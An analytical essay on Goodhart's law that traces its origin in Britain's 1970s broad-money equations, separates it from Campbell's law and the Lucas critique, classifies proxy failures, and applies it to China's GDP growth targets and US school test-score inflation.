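The equation for broad money failed almost at once. Hacche used the pre-reform equations to predict the next ten quarters. Broad money grew faster than predicted in nine of them, and in eight the error was more than twice the equation's standard error. For M1, only two errors were that large. Between the third quarter of 1971 and the first quarter of 1974, M1 grew by about 20% and broad money by about 75%.

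Hacche attributes the failure mainly to the reform. Under the old agreement, the big banks had paid a standard deposit rate, two percentage points below the Bank's own rate, and had not competed for large deposits. After the reform, they bid for large deposits at market rates. A rise in interest rates used to draw money out of the banks, but now it also raised the rates banks paid on deposits, so it could draw money in. At times deposits paid more interest than the safest companies were charged for loans, so those companies could profit by borrowing from a bank and depositing the money. This "round tripping" added to broad money without any increase in spending. When Hacche re-estimated the equation with data to the end of 1972 and added the new deposit rate, b rose to about 1, and the estimated effect of income changed too.

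Some economists argued instead that the authorities had let too much money into the economy, so people were holding more than they wanted, and the equation for money demand might still be right. Hacche replies that an excess of money should also have shown up in M1, and in households' broad money during 1972, but it did not. This is good evidence that the demand for broad money had changed. It does not show that the policy was sound, and Goodhart agrees that it was far too loose.

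The surge in broad money came before a surge in inflation, so most British monetarists concluded that broad money was the right thing to watch. The government set its first formal target for £M3 in 1976 (Wood, *The Monetary Policy Decision Process in the United Kingdom*). In 1981-82 the target was growth of 6 to 10%. £M3 grew by 15%, yet inflation fell about as fast as the government wanted. This second failure fits the popular idea of Goodhart's law better than the first, but it happened after Goodhart had stated the law.

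Accounts differ on which measure of money was involved. Dan Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, says it was M0, the monetary base, made up of cash and the banks' balances at the central bank. But Goodhart's memoir and Hacche's figures point to broad money. Some of Margaret Thatcher's advisers did want to control the monetary base, but the Bank, including Goodhart, successfully resisted.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas

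Goodhart presented a paper on these events in Sydney in 1975, later reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984). He had noticed that money equations had gone wrong in most developed countries, and that the worst failure was almost always in the measure the central bank had chosen to watch. He proposed, in what he calls a jocular footnote, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

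The version most people know is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". McIntyre (2000) traces it to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who published it in 1997, following Keith Hoskin's work on accountability. It drops "tend to" from Goodhart's original, as does Goodhart's own paraphrase in his memoir. It also requires a target, although Britain had no published money target in 1975, and it concerns a measure, whereas Goodhart was writing about a relation between measures. In 1973, for example, banks' deposits still added up to £M3, but the Bank could no longer infer from income, prices and interest rates how fast £M3 would grow.

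Two other ideas are often called Goodhart's law. The social scientist Donald Campbell held that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more others will try to corrupt it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes him as adding that the indicator will then "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) gives an example of both effects. A teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, so she announces that part of the grade will depend on how many questions students ask. The number of questions no longer shows who is engaged, and the class learns less than before because pointless questions take up lesson time.

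The *Lucas critique*, named after the economist Robert Lucas, is that a statistical relation cannot predict the effects of a different policy if it depends on the policy in force when the data were collected (Steele, 1999, *What is Goodhart's Law?*). Suppose a government has occasionally surprised households with a £1,000 tax rebate, and they have spent £200 of it and saved the rest. The government then promises the same rebate every year. Households can now count on the money, so they spend £900 of it. The old spending ratio of 0.2 was accurate only for unexpected rebates.

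Lucas also proposed a remedy, which is why Steele calls him less pessimistic than Goodhart. He wanted economists to model how people make the decision, in this case how they weigh lasting income against a windfall, and use that model to predict what people would do under each policy. This helps only if the model still holds under the new policy.

Goodhart reported a pattern without offering a theory of it. Lucas explained why a relation can change with policy, and his argument holds even when there is no proxy and nobody is gaming one. Campbell's law applies only when people have a stake in the indicator, and it predicts harm to the thing being measured as well as to the measure. The events of 1971 to 1974 are closest to the Lucas critique, because companies moved money into deposits that paid more, and most of them would have done so even if the Bank had never looked at £M3.

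### When selection is enough

Manheim and Garrabrant separate four mechanisms that people had been calling Goodhart's law. They imagine a regulator who wants to increase a construct but can see only a proxy for it. The regulator can *select*, by keeping only the cases that score above a threshold, or *intervene*, by changing something in the world. Regressional and extremal failures can arise from selection alone. Causal failure requires an intervention, and only adversarial failure requires another agent with its own aims.

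Suppose a power company wants to build wind farms on the sites that will produce the most electricity, but it has only a month of wind readings from each site, which it converts into a score. Both the score and the true output are measured relative to the average site. The score equals true output plus noise, because the month may have been unusually windy or calm. If output and noise are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1, then the score's reliability is 1/2. This is the same factor that shrank the slopes in regressions on a noisy proxy. A site's expected output is its score times the reliability, so a site that scores 4 has an expected output of 2. Choosing sites with high scores also tends to select sites that were measured in unusually windy months, which is called *regressional* failure.

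If the company takes the best-scoring 1% of a large number of sites, their scores average 3.8 and their output averages 1.9. With perfect information, it could have chosen sites with an average output of 2.7. The correlation between score and output is 0.71 across all sites but only 0.30 among the chosen ones, because their scores differ so little. The site with the highest score still has the highest expected output. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, consider this the easiest of the four failures to correct, since anyone who knows how noisy the score is can allow for it. For example, if a site needs an output of 3 to pay for itself, the company should turn down one that scores 4, because its expected output is only 2.

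Arguably no relation has broken here, because output was expected to be half the score before the company chose and still is afterwards. Manheim and Garrabrant include the case because it affects every imperfect measure. The effect is mild only when extreme errors are rare, and *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if they are common enough, the proxy and the construct can be negatively related among the top scores.

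Regressional failure might explain part of the pattern Goodhart noticed. In a later note, *Goodhart's law*, he says that countries tended to choose the measure of money whose relation to incomes had been the most stable. Some of that stability was probably luck, so one would expect the relation to be less stable afterwards even if nobody used it. This explanation does not fit Britain well. Goodhart and Crockett had found both measures stable, and the Bank preferred £M3 because it could connect that measure to bank lending. Wood found no published official study of whether £M3 was the best predictor of inflation.

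*Extremal* failure occurs when selection reaches cases unlike any in the data. Suppose, with invented figures, that a site with an average wind of w metres per second produces 20w − w² units of electricity. The w² term is subtracted because turbines shut down in storms, which are more common at windier sites. All the company's farms have average winds between 5 and 7, where the line 36 + 8w is within one unit of the true output. The company therefore uses the line to choose its next site, and picks a mountain ridge with an average wind of 14. The line predicts 148 units, but the ridge produces 84, the same as a site with an average wind of 6.

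More data from the existing farms would hardly help, since a line and a curve look alike over such a short range. The company also can't shrink its estimate by a known fraction, as it could with noise, because its records don't show how large the error is. It can only stay near the winds it has experience with, or build one turbine on the ridge as a test. Manheim and Garrabrant add that the instrument itself may fail at the extremes, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

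### When somebody has to act

*Causal* failure occurs when a regulator changes the proxy in a way that does not change the construct. Steele's example is wedding rings. Couples buy rings before they marry, and many have children afterwards, so ring sales predict births. Suppose 1,000 couples a year buy rings in a town and 800 babies follow. A government that wants fewer births limits sales to 500 couples a year and expects 400 babies. But couples marry without rings or have children without marrying, and about 800 babies are still born. Ring sales are an effect of the decision to start a family, and changing an effect does not change its cause. The heart drugs, which suppressed extra beats while more patients died, failed partly for this reason.

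If the government had only wanted to select the towns that needed more midwives, it could have kept using ring sales. A proxy that predicts a construct well can therefore be useless for changing it. The best way to check whether changing the proxy will change the construct is to test it in an experiment.

A relation can break even when the regulator understood it correctly. A company may know exactly how much electricity a turbine produces at each wind speed. But turbines take energy out of the wind, as Manheim and Garrabrant point out, so if the company builds enough of them, the wind will be weaker than it was when the company measured it.

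In *adversarial* failure, other people respond to the rule. Suppose that 10 of 100 possible sites are windy and score 4, and the other 90 score 0. Twenty landowners with poor sites want the rent, so they find out how the company chooses and put the gauge on a tall mast, which raises their scores to 5. If the company accepts every site that scores at least 4, it gets 30 sites, of which 10 are windy. If it raises the threshold to 5, it gets 20 sites, none of them windy. With ordinary noise, a higher threshold raised the expected output of the chosen sites, but here it excludes all the windy ones.

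The landowners need not wish the company any harm, and the company did not ask them to do anything. In other cases, the regulator creates the motive by offering a reward. In the standard story, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly a legend, British officials in India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

The Bank of England's "corset" is a better documented case. Introduced at the end of 1973, the scheme limited how fast each bank's interest-bearing deposits could grow, and £M3 growth slowed quickly. When the Bank brought the corset back in 1976, the banks were better prepared, and business moved into forms that £M3 did not count. The government abolished the scheme in 1980. The Bank expected the returning business to raise £M3 by a little over 2% in a month, Goodhart recalls, but it had underestimated how much business had moved, and the rise was nearly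 5%.

Manheim suggests several defences against gaming, such as keeping the metric secret, choosing it at random, or deciding on it only after people have acted. People may reasonably object to being judged by a rule they cannot see. These defences also work only when people would change their behaviour if they knew the metric. They would have helped against the landowners, but not with the turbine, which shuts down in a storm whether or not the metric is secret.

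### Targets that work

A measure can stay accurate after it becomes a target, so the popular version of Goodhart's law, that every target ruins its measure, is false if taken literally. A thermostat switches the heating on when a room falls below a target temperature, and the thermometer remains as accurate as before. Davies adds the eradication of smallpox, where the number of infections was both the target and a very good measure of progress. He also argues that the alternative to targets is worse than people think. No manager can keep a large organisation in her head, so she needs to track some numbers and act when they drift too far.

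Mari and Ruffini (2018), in *An analysis of Goodhart's law toward a shared conceptual framework of measurement*, also begin with the thermostat. They argue that for the law to hold, the people being measured must know they are being measured, be able to change in response, and have an interest in doing so. An employee facing an appraisal meets all three conditions, unlike the air in a room, which meets none.

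Mari and Ruffini's version describes adversarial failure well, but it is too narrow to cover other failures. The wind meets none of its conditions, yet the company that chose the mountain ridge was still wrong. The companies that moved their money into deposits that paid more interest in 1972 did not care what £M3 was, so this version would also leave out the case that gave Goodhart's law its name.

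Davies instead reads Goodhart's law as a claim about proxies for things we cannot observe. He concludes that we should target what we care about rather than something related to it that is easier to measure. He says central banks have largely done this by giving up money-supply targets and targeting inflation itself. The advice is good where it can be followed, and it would have spared the government its rings policy and the Bank several embarrassing years with £M3. But it is of limited use for welfare or learning, because every available measure of them is a proxy.

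Targeting the thing itself also does not prevent gaming, as Davies acknowledges. Officials see only the smallpox infections that somebody reports, and a district officer who will lose his job over an outbreak can write down chickenpox. A tenant who wants more heat than the landlord allows can hold a bag of ice against the thermostat. A government can game an inflation target too. In 1979 the British government raised the main sales tax from 8% to 15%, which helped to push up prices. A government with inflation above its target could use the same effect in reverse by cutting the tax for a year.

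The people who set a target may care no more about the truth than the people who have to meet it. In *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart observes that authorities want to claim success and may ignore manipulation of the result when they see it.

A direct measure is safest when a false report is hard to keep up. Hidden smallpox cases infect other people, and eventually there are too many to pass off as chickenpox. A local official whose promotion depends on GDP growth, as in China, runs less risk of being caught overstating it, because no outbreak follows to expose the false figure.

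## What happened when GDP growth became an official target

Chinese officials who are about to miss a growth target can report growth that did not happen, or they can borrow money and build enough to meet the target. Economists have found evidence of both. False reports make GDP a worse measure of production. Extra building is production, so GDP may still measure output correctly, but it can become a worse proxy for how companies and households are doing.

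### How targets rise on the way down

China's leaders settle on a national growth target in December and announce it in March. Provinces, cities, counties and townships each set their own target after negotiating with the government above them. Chang, Wang and Xiong (2025), in *Taming Cycles*, found that from 2004 to 2022 the provinces' average target was higher than the national one, and the cities' average was higher still. Before 2010 each step added about two percentage points, so when the national target was 8%, provinces aimed for about 10% and cities for about 12%.

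Setting a high target helps protect a local government from falling short of what the level above expects. Suppose the centre expects a province to grow by 6%. If the province aims for 7% and reaches 6.5%, it misses its own target but still satisfies the centre. Its target also pushes its cities to aim for at least 7%, and they may choose 8% for the same reasons. Provinces rarely set targets below the national one. Jilin did in 2018, choosing 6% when the national target was 6.5%, and cited the difficulty of moving away from heavy industry.

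Officials care about these numbers because each level of government appoints the leaders of the level below and has long judged them mainly by economic growth. Kefan Chen estimates that a better result relative to the target raises an official's chance of promotion by 9–10%. According to research that Chang and colleagues cite, young leaders set especially high targets, and so do those near retirement, for whom a promotion can mean extra years in office. It is less clear what stops targets from rising without limit. In a comment published with the paper, the economist David Yang reasons that missing a self-imposed target must carry some penalty, yet many places miss theirs.

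Targets also go up more easily than they come down. An official who lowers a target in a bad year may look weak to superiors and give subordinates a reason to relax. Among cities with the same growth, those that had met their target were about 12 percentage points more likely to raise it the next year. Each percentage point of growth above the target increased that likelihood by about 10 more points. Below the target, each point of growth changed it by only about 4. These figures don't measure how far cities cut their targets after a bad year, but the average city target stayed above national growth in every year from 2011 to 2019.

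Between 2003 and 2007, GDP growth beat the national target by about two percentage points or more every year. From 2012 to 2019, it stayed within 0.4 points of the target. The first published figures for 2014 and 2015 were 0.1 points short, and later revisions raised both to exactly the target.

### Too few near misses

If officials adjust their figures to meet targets, very few places should report that they just missed. In *GDP management to meet or beat growth targets*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2018) found that growth figures that just met or beat the target were about five times as common as near misses in prefectures, the level of government that includes most large cities, and about four times as common in provinces.

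The method comes from accounting, where researchers had noticed that companies report suspiciously few small losses and suspiciously many small profits. *GDP Management to Meet or Beat Growth Targets* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2014), an early draft of the same study, subtracts each place's target from its reported growth and sorts the results into narrow bands, 0.1 percentage points wide for prefectures. If nobody is adjusting the figures to meet targets, the number of places should change smoothly from band to band, so each band should hold roughly the average of its two neighbours. Suppose 20 prefectures fall 0.2 points short of their target and 30 meet it exactly. About 25 should then fall 0.1 points short. If only 5 do, some of the 30 probably fell just short but reported that they had met the target.

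Rounding could also produce a jump. If targets are whole numbers and officials round growth to whole numbers, many growth figures will equal the target even if nobody is trying to meet it. But rounding would not explain why Lyu and colleagues found a stronger effect under governors who had served longer, or who had no political connections to higher officials and so presumably depended more on their results.

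The jump looks the same whether officials changed the report or the economy. The early draft calls these "paper management" and "real management". Li Keqiang, who later became premier, reportedly told the US ambassador in 2007 that China's GDP figures were unreliable and that he looked at electricity use, rail freight and bank loans instead. To separate the two kinds of management, Lv and colleagues used similar indicators to predict each province's growth, then treated the predicted part as real and the remainder as managed on paper. The jump appeared only in the remainder.

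This is weaker evidence of false reporting than it seems. The indicators explained on average only about 9% of the differences in growth between provinces, so the remainder also contains most of the real growth. The draft also found signs of real management, because the jump was clear only in provinces where public spending or bank lending had risen a lot. Chen compared companies' figures with their energy use and pollution when their city was close to its target, and concluded that much of the jump in the figures reflected actual activity.

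Some of the reports were certainly false, because Liaoning, Inner Mongolia and Tianjin admitted in 2017 and 2018 that they had inflated their GDP. Higher levels of government seem to expect inflated figures. In the draft's data, a region's reported growth was always lower than the average growth of the places within it. In the first half of 2014, the provinces' GDPs added up to 12.56% more than the national figure, partly because two provinces sometimes count the same output. But nobody can tell from the jump how much of it comes from false figures and how much from late spending.

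### Comparing reported growth with light at night

Light seen from space provides an independent check on reported GDP, and officials cannot easily alter it. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compares the two in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. It tests whether the same growth in light goes with higher reported GDP growth in autocracies than in democracies. This comparison does not assume that light measures output accurately.

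The basic equation, from *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?*, a 2018 draft of the study, is

log GDP = β log L + γA + δ(A × log L) + country and year effects

Here L is the amount of light and A is a score for how autocratic the country is. The country and year effects remove fixed differences between countries and changes that affect all countries in the same year. If δ is above zero, a given rise in light goes with a larger rise in reported GDP in autocracies. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% more light goes with 3% more reported GDP in democracies and 4% more in autocracies. If light and actual output are related in the same way in both, the autocracies have overstated their growth by a third.

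Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%. In the Becker Friedman Institute's example, a government reports true growth of 2% as 2.7%. The 35% figure is an average for autocracies, not an estimate for China, although Yang notes that China's growth is among the most inflated by this method. Correcting for the overstatement raises the number of democracies among the period's 20 fastest-growing economies from five to ten.

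In a 2022 interview published by the Harris School of Public Policy, *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, Martinez says the excess is concentrated in public investment and government consumption. He found none in international trade, where the other country keeps its own record of each shipment.

One objection is that Martinez used data from the older DMSP satellites, whose flaws Gibson, Olivia and Boe-Gibson list as blurring, top-coding, a lack of calibration and changes in the sensor's sensitivity. Top-coding could create a false result if fast-growing autocracies have many city centres already at the top of the brightness scale, because their GDP would rise while their recorded light did not. Blurring should matter less than it did for villages in the Philippines, since most stray light stays within a country's borders. The difference between autocracies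 and democracies remained after Martinez allowed for top-coding and changes of satellite.

Another objection is that autocracies may have different kinds of economies. A country that grows by building mines may add less light per pound of output than one that grows by building shopping centres. The 2018 draft reports checks for the mix of industries, the composition of GDP, urbanisation, access to electricity and the quality of the statistical office, none of which explained the result.

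Martinez also found that the excess was larger when governments had more reason to exaggerate, in years of low growth and in the year before an election. The most telling test uses the income limit for foreign aid. A poor country can lose access to grants and cheap loans from the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries if its income per head rises above a threshold, so it has a reason not to look richer than it is. Among countries that started below the threshold, the excess appeared only after they had passed it. A difference in industries would not easily explain that timing.

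These tests indicate that deliberate exaggeration is likely, but they do not show that all of the 35% is false. Governments can raise reported public investment by claiming to have built a road that does not exist or by building one that few people use, and neither adds much light. Yang asks how much of the earlier evidence of overreporting reflects real but wasteful growth.

### Borrowing to close the gap

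Chang and colleagues look for that kind of growth in local governments' spending. They call the difference between a region's growth and its target the GDP gap, and ask what happens to investment, land sales and debt when the gap is negative. Because slow growth can affect all three, they compare regions with similar growth but different targets. Their estimates, based on data for 2004 to 2022, imply that if two provinces both grow by 7%, but one had aimed for 7.5% and the other for 8.5%, infrastructure investment rises by about 0.4% of GDP more in the second province.

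Construction raises a region's GDP quickly because China's accounting rules let the region count part of a project's value before the work is finished. Local governments keep a stock of planned roads, subways and airports that they can start mid-year. Provinces that hit their target exactly had raised infrastructure investment by about 1.25% of GDP more than the others, which suggests that some of the jump at the target came from construction.

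The regular budget is fixed at the start of the year, so the money has to come from elsewhere. Urban land belongs to the state, but local governments administer it and keep the proceeds when they sell it. For each percentage point by which a city missed its target, land sales rose by about 0.07% of GDP, and debt rose by 0.76% of GDP in data for 2015 to 2022. Most of this borrowing went through financing vehicles, which are companies that local governments set up to borrow on their behalf. These companies' debts do not count as official local debt. Debt rose by more than infrastructure investment did, perhaps because cities also subsidised companies and some officials used projects to enrich themselves.

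Chang and colleagues then estimate how much debt the targets caused from 2011 to 2019. They add up the amounts by which cities' average target exceeded growth in each year, which comes to 18.4 percentage points, and multiply by the estimated response:

18.4 × 0.76 = 14.0% of GDP

They call this estimate conservative because a city that borrows enough to meet its target has no shortfall and so adds nothing to the sum. But the estimate could also be too high. The 18.4 points come from comparing cities' targets with national growth. Cities usually reported faster growth than that, so their leaders probably faced smaller shortfalls. The response of 0.76 is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 1.5, which implies extra debt of between 1% and 27% of GDP.

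The cause is also uncertain. An ambitious new mayor may both set a high target and like to build, in which case a lower target would not have stopped the building. Chang and colleagues control for lasting differences between cities but not for changes of leader. When they replaced current growth with the previous year's, which this year's spending cannot affect, the responses of land sales and debt barely changed, and the infrastructure response rose to about 0.7% of GDP. Kenneth Rogoff, the other discussant, finds the argument convincing but thinks later work could do more to separate cause from effect. The evidence is strongest for the narrower claim that officials under pressure from a target took actions beyond editing their reports.

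### A worse guide to companies and households

The extra spending raised GDP, but GDP growth became less informative about the rest of the economy. Chang and colleagues compared how three other measures moved with GDP growth before the 2008 financial crisis and after the stimulus that followed. The first two rows of the table show the percentage-point change associated with one more percentage point of provincial GDP growth. The last row uses city data and is in standard deviations.

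| Measure | 2002–2008 | 2011–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue growth of listed companies | 1.77 | −0.07 |
| Growth in retail sales (household demand) | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Productivity | 0.16 | 0.04 |

All three relations were statistically significant in the earlier period and none was in the later one, but this doesn't show that all three weakened. Given the uncertainty in the estimates, only the fall for company revenue is larger than chance would easily produce. The falls for retail sales and productivity could be noise.

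Chang and colleagues suggest two reasons for the change. After decades of construction, another motorway adds less to what nearby companies can produce, and local governments' borrowing leaves less credit for private firms. Part of the change may come from the data. Listed companies may have started selling more outside the province where they are headquartered, which would weaken the first relation regardless of what officials did. GDP growth also varied less after 2010, so if its errors stayed the same size, it became less reliable, which would shrink the slopes. False reports would have the same effect, but Chang and colleagues doubt that they alone could have kept growth so smooth for so long, because the central government checks local figures.

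Rogoff is more suspicious of the figures and doubts that an economy with falling or nearly flat prices is growing by 5%. He adds that the three economists are probably wise not to question official statistics, because China currently bans doing so. Their silence therefore does little to show that the figures are sound.

In China, GDP growth was already a target in 2002, and officials already competed for promotion on it. For several years it remained a good guide to company revenue and household demand. Then growth slowed and the targets became hard to reach, so officials had to do things they would not otherwise have done. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *How China's GDP Targets Shape Its Economy* summarises the findings with the popular version of Goodhart's law, but the case better fits Goodhart's original wording, which is about pressure.

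### What the spending achieved

The targets also had benefits. China's growth fell from 10.3% in 2010 to 6.1% in 2019 without the sharp recessions that most countries occasionally have. When companies' revenue fell, infrastructure investment usually rose and offset part of the loss. A subway project that kept someone employed in 2012 helped that person's family, even if few people ride the subway. China also has more than 40,000 km of high-speed railway. In the discussion of the paper, Wendy Edelberg suggested that a Chinese official might say the returns on such projects are slow to arrive. The data end in 2019, so they cannot rule this out for projects finished late in the decade.

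Rogoff thinks that falling returns on property and infrastructure are a deeper problem than the debt, and would hold growth back even if Beijing dealt with the bad loans. Much of the construction was in smaller cities, many with shrinking populations. He also repeats the economist Robert Barro's point that GDP, as a measure of welfare, counts an investment twice, once when it is built and again when it helps to produce other things. A bridge is useful only for what people later do with it, so a country that invests over 40% of its GDP, as China does, looks better off than it is.

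The discussants and the authors disagree somewhat about the remedy. Wei Xiong, one of the authors, would tie officials' incentives more closely to household demand and consumption. Yang thinks the distortions would probably survive a change of metric, since officials would still compete to set high targets and find it hard to lower them. Rewarding consumption would at least give officials a goal closer to welfare than construction is. But a mayor could also raise this year's consumption with borrowed money, for example by handing out shopping vouchers, so Yang's objection is serious. Yang also warns that lower targets could do harm if high ones help to coordinate local governments and encourage businesses to invest.

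### The targets for 2026

Sixteen of China's 31 provinces missed their GDP growth targets in 2025, which was not unusual outside the pandemic years, according to an analysis published by the Information Office of Shanghai Municipality (2026). Guangdong, the largest provincial economy, grew by 3.9% against a target of around 5%, according to China Briefing's *China's 2025 Local GDP Results and 2026 Targets*.

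The provinces then lowered their growth targets slightly. *China's 31 Provinces Set Development Targets for 2026* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports an average target of 5.04%, down from 5.24% the year before. Provincial targets also exceed the national target by less than they used to. Weighted by the size of each province's economy, the average provincial target for 2025 was 5.25%, which was 0.25 percentage points above the national target of 5%. The gap averaged 0.67 points over the past decade and about two points before 2010.

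China's provincial GDP growth targets now vary with local conditions. Xizang (Tibet) is aiming for more than 7%, while Liaoning, Yunnan, Qinghai and Tianjin, which all have serious debt problems, chose around 4.5%. Caixin Global's *China's Provinces Set a Pragmatic Floor for 2026 Growth* (2026) reports that Xinjiang is aiming for 8% growth in fixed-asset investment, almost twice the national average, while provinces that are restructuring their debts have mostly lowered their investment targets.

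Liaoning's GDP growth target is among the lowest in the country, but it is about 0.8 percentage points above the province's 2025 growth of 3.7%. Liaoning has also cut its target for investment growth from 8% to 3%. It is therefore aiming for faster GDP growth while planning a smaller increase in investment, which provinces have usually relied on for growth.

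## How test scores become the goal, and how people come to value the measure itself

GDP aims to count everything an economy produces for sale, but a school test covers only a small part of what pupils should learn. People use the results to infer how well pupils have learned the rest, much as a pollster uses a thousand interviews to infer a country's opinions. The inference works as long as nobody gives the tested material special treatment. Once governments reward schools for high scores, teachers have a reason to concentrate on that material.

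### From a sample to a syllabus

Suppose a maths course has 100 topics and a class knows 60 of them. If the test draws its questions at random, the class will score about 60%. But test makers tend to return to the same topics, partly because some skills are cheap to test and partly because repeated questions let them compare one year with the next. *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025) cites a comparison of 138 pairs of US state standards and tests that found some required content went untested year after year. Suppose teachers notice that only 40 of the 100 topics ever come up, and spend more time on those. If the class ends up knowing 36 of the 40 but only 18 of the other 60, its score rises to 90%, even though it now knows 54 topics instead of 60.

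Ho and Polikoff call this *reallocation*, a term they take from Daniel Koretz, who did much of the early research on inflated scores. *Coaching* means training pupils in things that aren't part of the subject. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a pupil who knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 70%. If she learns to rule out two obviously wrong options on each question she guesses, she will score about 80% without knowing any more maths.

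In the United States, the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 required states to aim for 100% of pupils to be proficient in maths and English by 2014, and schools that kept missing the yearly targets faced sanctions that could end in closure. Judging schools by how many pupils pass also gives teachers a reason to favour some pupils over others. Neal and Schanzenbach (2007), in *Left Behind By Design*, point out that a school gains little from helping pupils who will pass anyway or who have no chance of passing soon. After Chicago introduced such rules, scores rose for fifth-graders in the middle of the range, but the weakest pupils did no better than before.

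### Paying for one task out of two

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) sets out the standard economic model of this problem. An employee has several tasks, and her employer can measure only some of them. A bonus for a measured task makes her work harder at it, but it also means she gives up bonus money whenever she spends time on the others.

In Holmström and Milgrom's starkest case, an employee doesn't mind which of two equally tiring tasks she does. On a fixed salary, she will do a certain amount of work and divide it as her employer asks. But even a tiny bonus for the measured task moves all her effort there, so an employer who needs both tasks done should pay no bonus. Holmström and Milgrom had in mind, among other things, proposals to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores.

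Most teachers care about both kinds of work, so their effort probably shifts more gradually. Suppose a teacher spends t₁ hours a week on tested skills and t₂ hours on untested ones, such as writing long essays, and gets a bonus of α for each hour's worth of tested skill. She chooses the hours that maximise

15t₁ − ½t₁² + 15t₂ − ½t₂² + αt₁ − ½(t₁ + t₂)²

The first four terms are the satisfaction she gets from each kind of teaching, which grows more slowly with every extra hour. Then come the bonus and, with a minus sign, her tiredness. The solution is

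t₁ = 5 + 2α/3 and t₂ = 5 − α/3

If pupils need both kinds of skill, we can represent what they learn by t₁ × t₂.

| Bonus (α) | Hours on tested skills | Hours on untested skills | Learning (t₁ × t₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 28 |
| 6 | 9 | 3 | 27 |
| 9 | 11 | 2 | 22 |
| 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |

A small bonus helps because the teacher works more hours in total and the untested skills lose little, but a large bonus does harm. The test score depends only on t₁ and rises in every row, so a school board that saw only the score would keep raising the bonus.

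The result would change if the two tasks supported each other. When vocabulary drills make essays easier to teach, a bonus for vocabulary can increase the time a teacher gives to both. So in the model, whether rewarding test scores helps or harms pupils depends on how strong the reward is and how the tested skills relate to the untested ones.

### Checking the gains with a second test

If pupils have really learned more, they should also do better on another test of the same subject that nobody prepared them for. Researchers call this second test an *audit test*.

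Koretz, Robert Linn and colleagues reported an early trial of the idea in 1991. When a large school district switched to a new maths test, its third-graders' average immediately fell by about half a school year, then climbed back to its old level over the next four years. The researchers then gave the old test to randomly chosen classes, who scored about half a school year lower on it than pupils had when it was the official test. Pupils did better on whichever test their teachers were preparing them for. Koretz and his co-authors had promised not to name the district or the tests, and *Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this research, objects that the case against high stakes rests largely on such evidence. It blames lax test security for inflated scores.

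Later studies compared gains on state tests with gains on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to samples of pupils in each state. No pupil or school gets a result from NAEP, and each pupil answers only some of the questions, so the whole test can cover more of the subject. The best-known case is Texas, where the state test decided whether pupils could graduate and affected how principals and teachers were evaluated. Scores on it rose so fast in the 1990s that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared those gains with the state's gains on NAEP. In 2007, Brian Jacob made the same comparison for four states and Ho made it for 26. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), the most recent comparison, covers 628 pairs of two-year changes between 2009 and 2024, leaving out the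 pandemic.

The table converts their results to gains per year, in standard deviations. A gain of 0.1 would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 54th.

| Pupils | State test | NAEP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, grade 4 reading, 1994–98 | 0.08 to 0.12 | 0.03 to 0.04 | Klein and colleagues |
| New York, grade 8 maths, 2005–09 | over 0.12 | under 0.03 | Ho and Polikoff |
| Four states, maths, 1992–2003 | 0.09 | 0.05 | Jacob |
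| Four states, reading, 1992–2003 | 0.06 | 0.02 | Jacob |
| 26 states, 2003–05 | 0.06 | 0.015 | Ho |
| Up to 50 states and Washington DC, 2009–24 | 0.03 | 0.007 | reardon and colleagues |

NAEP scores rose less than state scores in every row. In Jacob's maths comparison, the NAEP gain was just over half the state gain, but in New York it was less than a fifth.

Inflation is only one possible reason for the gap, and reardon and colleagues don't treat the gap as proof of it. Teachers may have moved towards the state's own curriculum, as the state wanted, and pupils may have begun to try harder on the test that counted. A constant lack of effort on NAEP would not explain the gap, because it would lower scores in both years. The gap is also hard to explain by stakes alone. The law that replaced No Child Left Behind in 2015 limited sanctions mostly to the lowest 5% of schools, but the gap since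 then has been about 0.05 standard deviations every two years, much the same as for the whole period.

They also found that two-year changes in NAEP scores have a reliability of 0.49, so about half of the variation between states in those changes is sampling error. Averages over many states are therefore more trustworthy than single cases, including Kentucky, which critics of testing often cite. Kentucky paid schools whose scores improved and planned to penalise those whose scores didn't, according to *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996). Koretz told Education Week (2008) that from 1992 to 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test but fell slightly on NAEP. Different content probably doesn't explain this, since Kentucky had designed its test partly around NAEP's. But the state's NAEP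 reading scores rose by a statistically significant amount from 1994 to 1998, according to *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999).

In Texas, the gap between Black and White pupils widened slightly on NAEP but shrank on the state test, until it was about half the size of the NAEP gap. Part of the difference may come from the state test being too easy. If strong pupils already get nearly everything right, weaker ones catch up in score even when the real gap stays the same. Haney, in *The Myth of the Texas Miracle in Education*, adds that between 1994 and 1997 the share of pupils passing all the state's graduation tests rose by 20%, while the share passing a college-readiness test fell from 65.2% to 43.3%. The fall in the readiness pass rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because it could also happen if more of the weaker pupils took the test.

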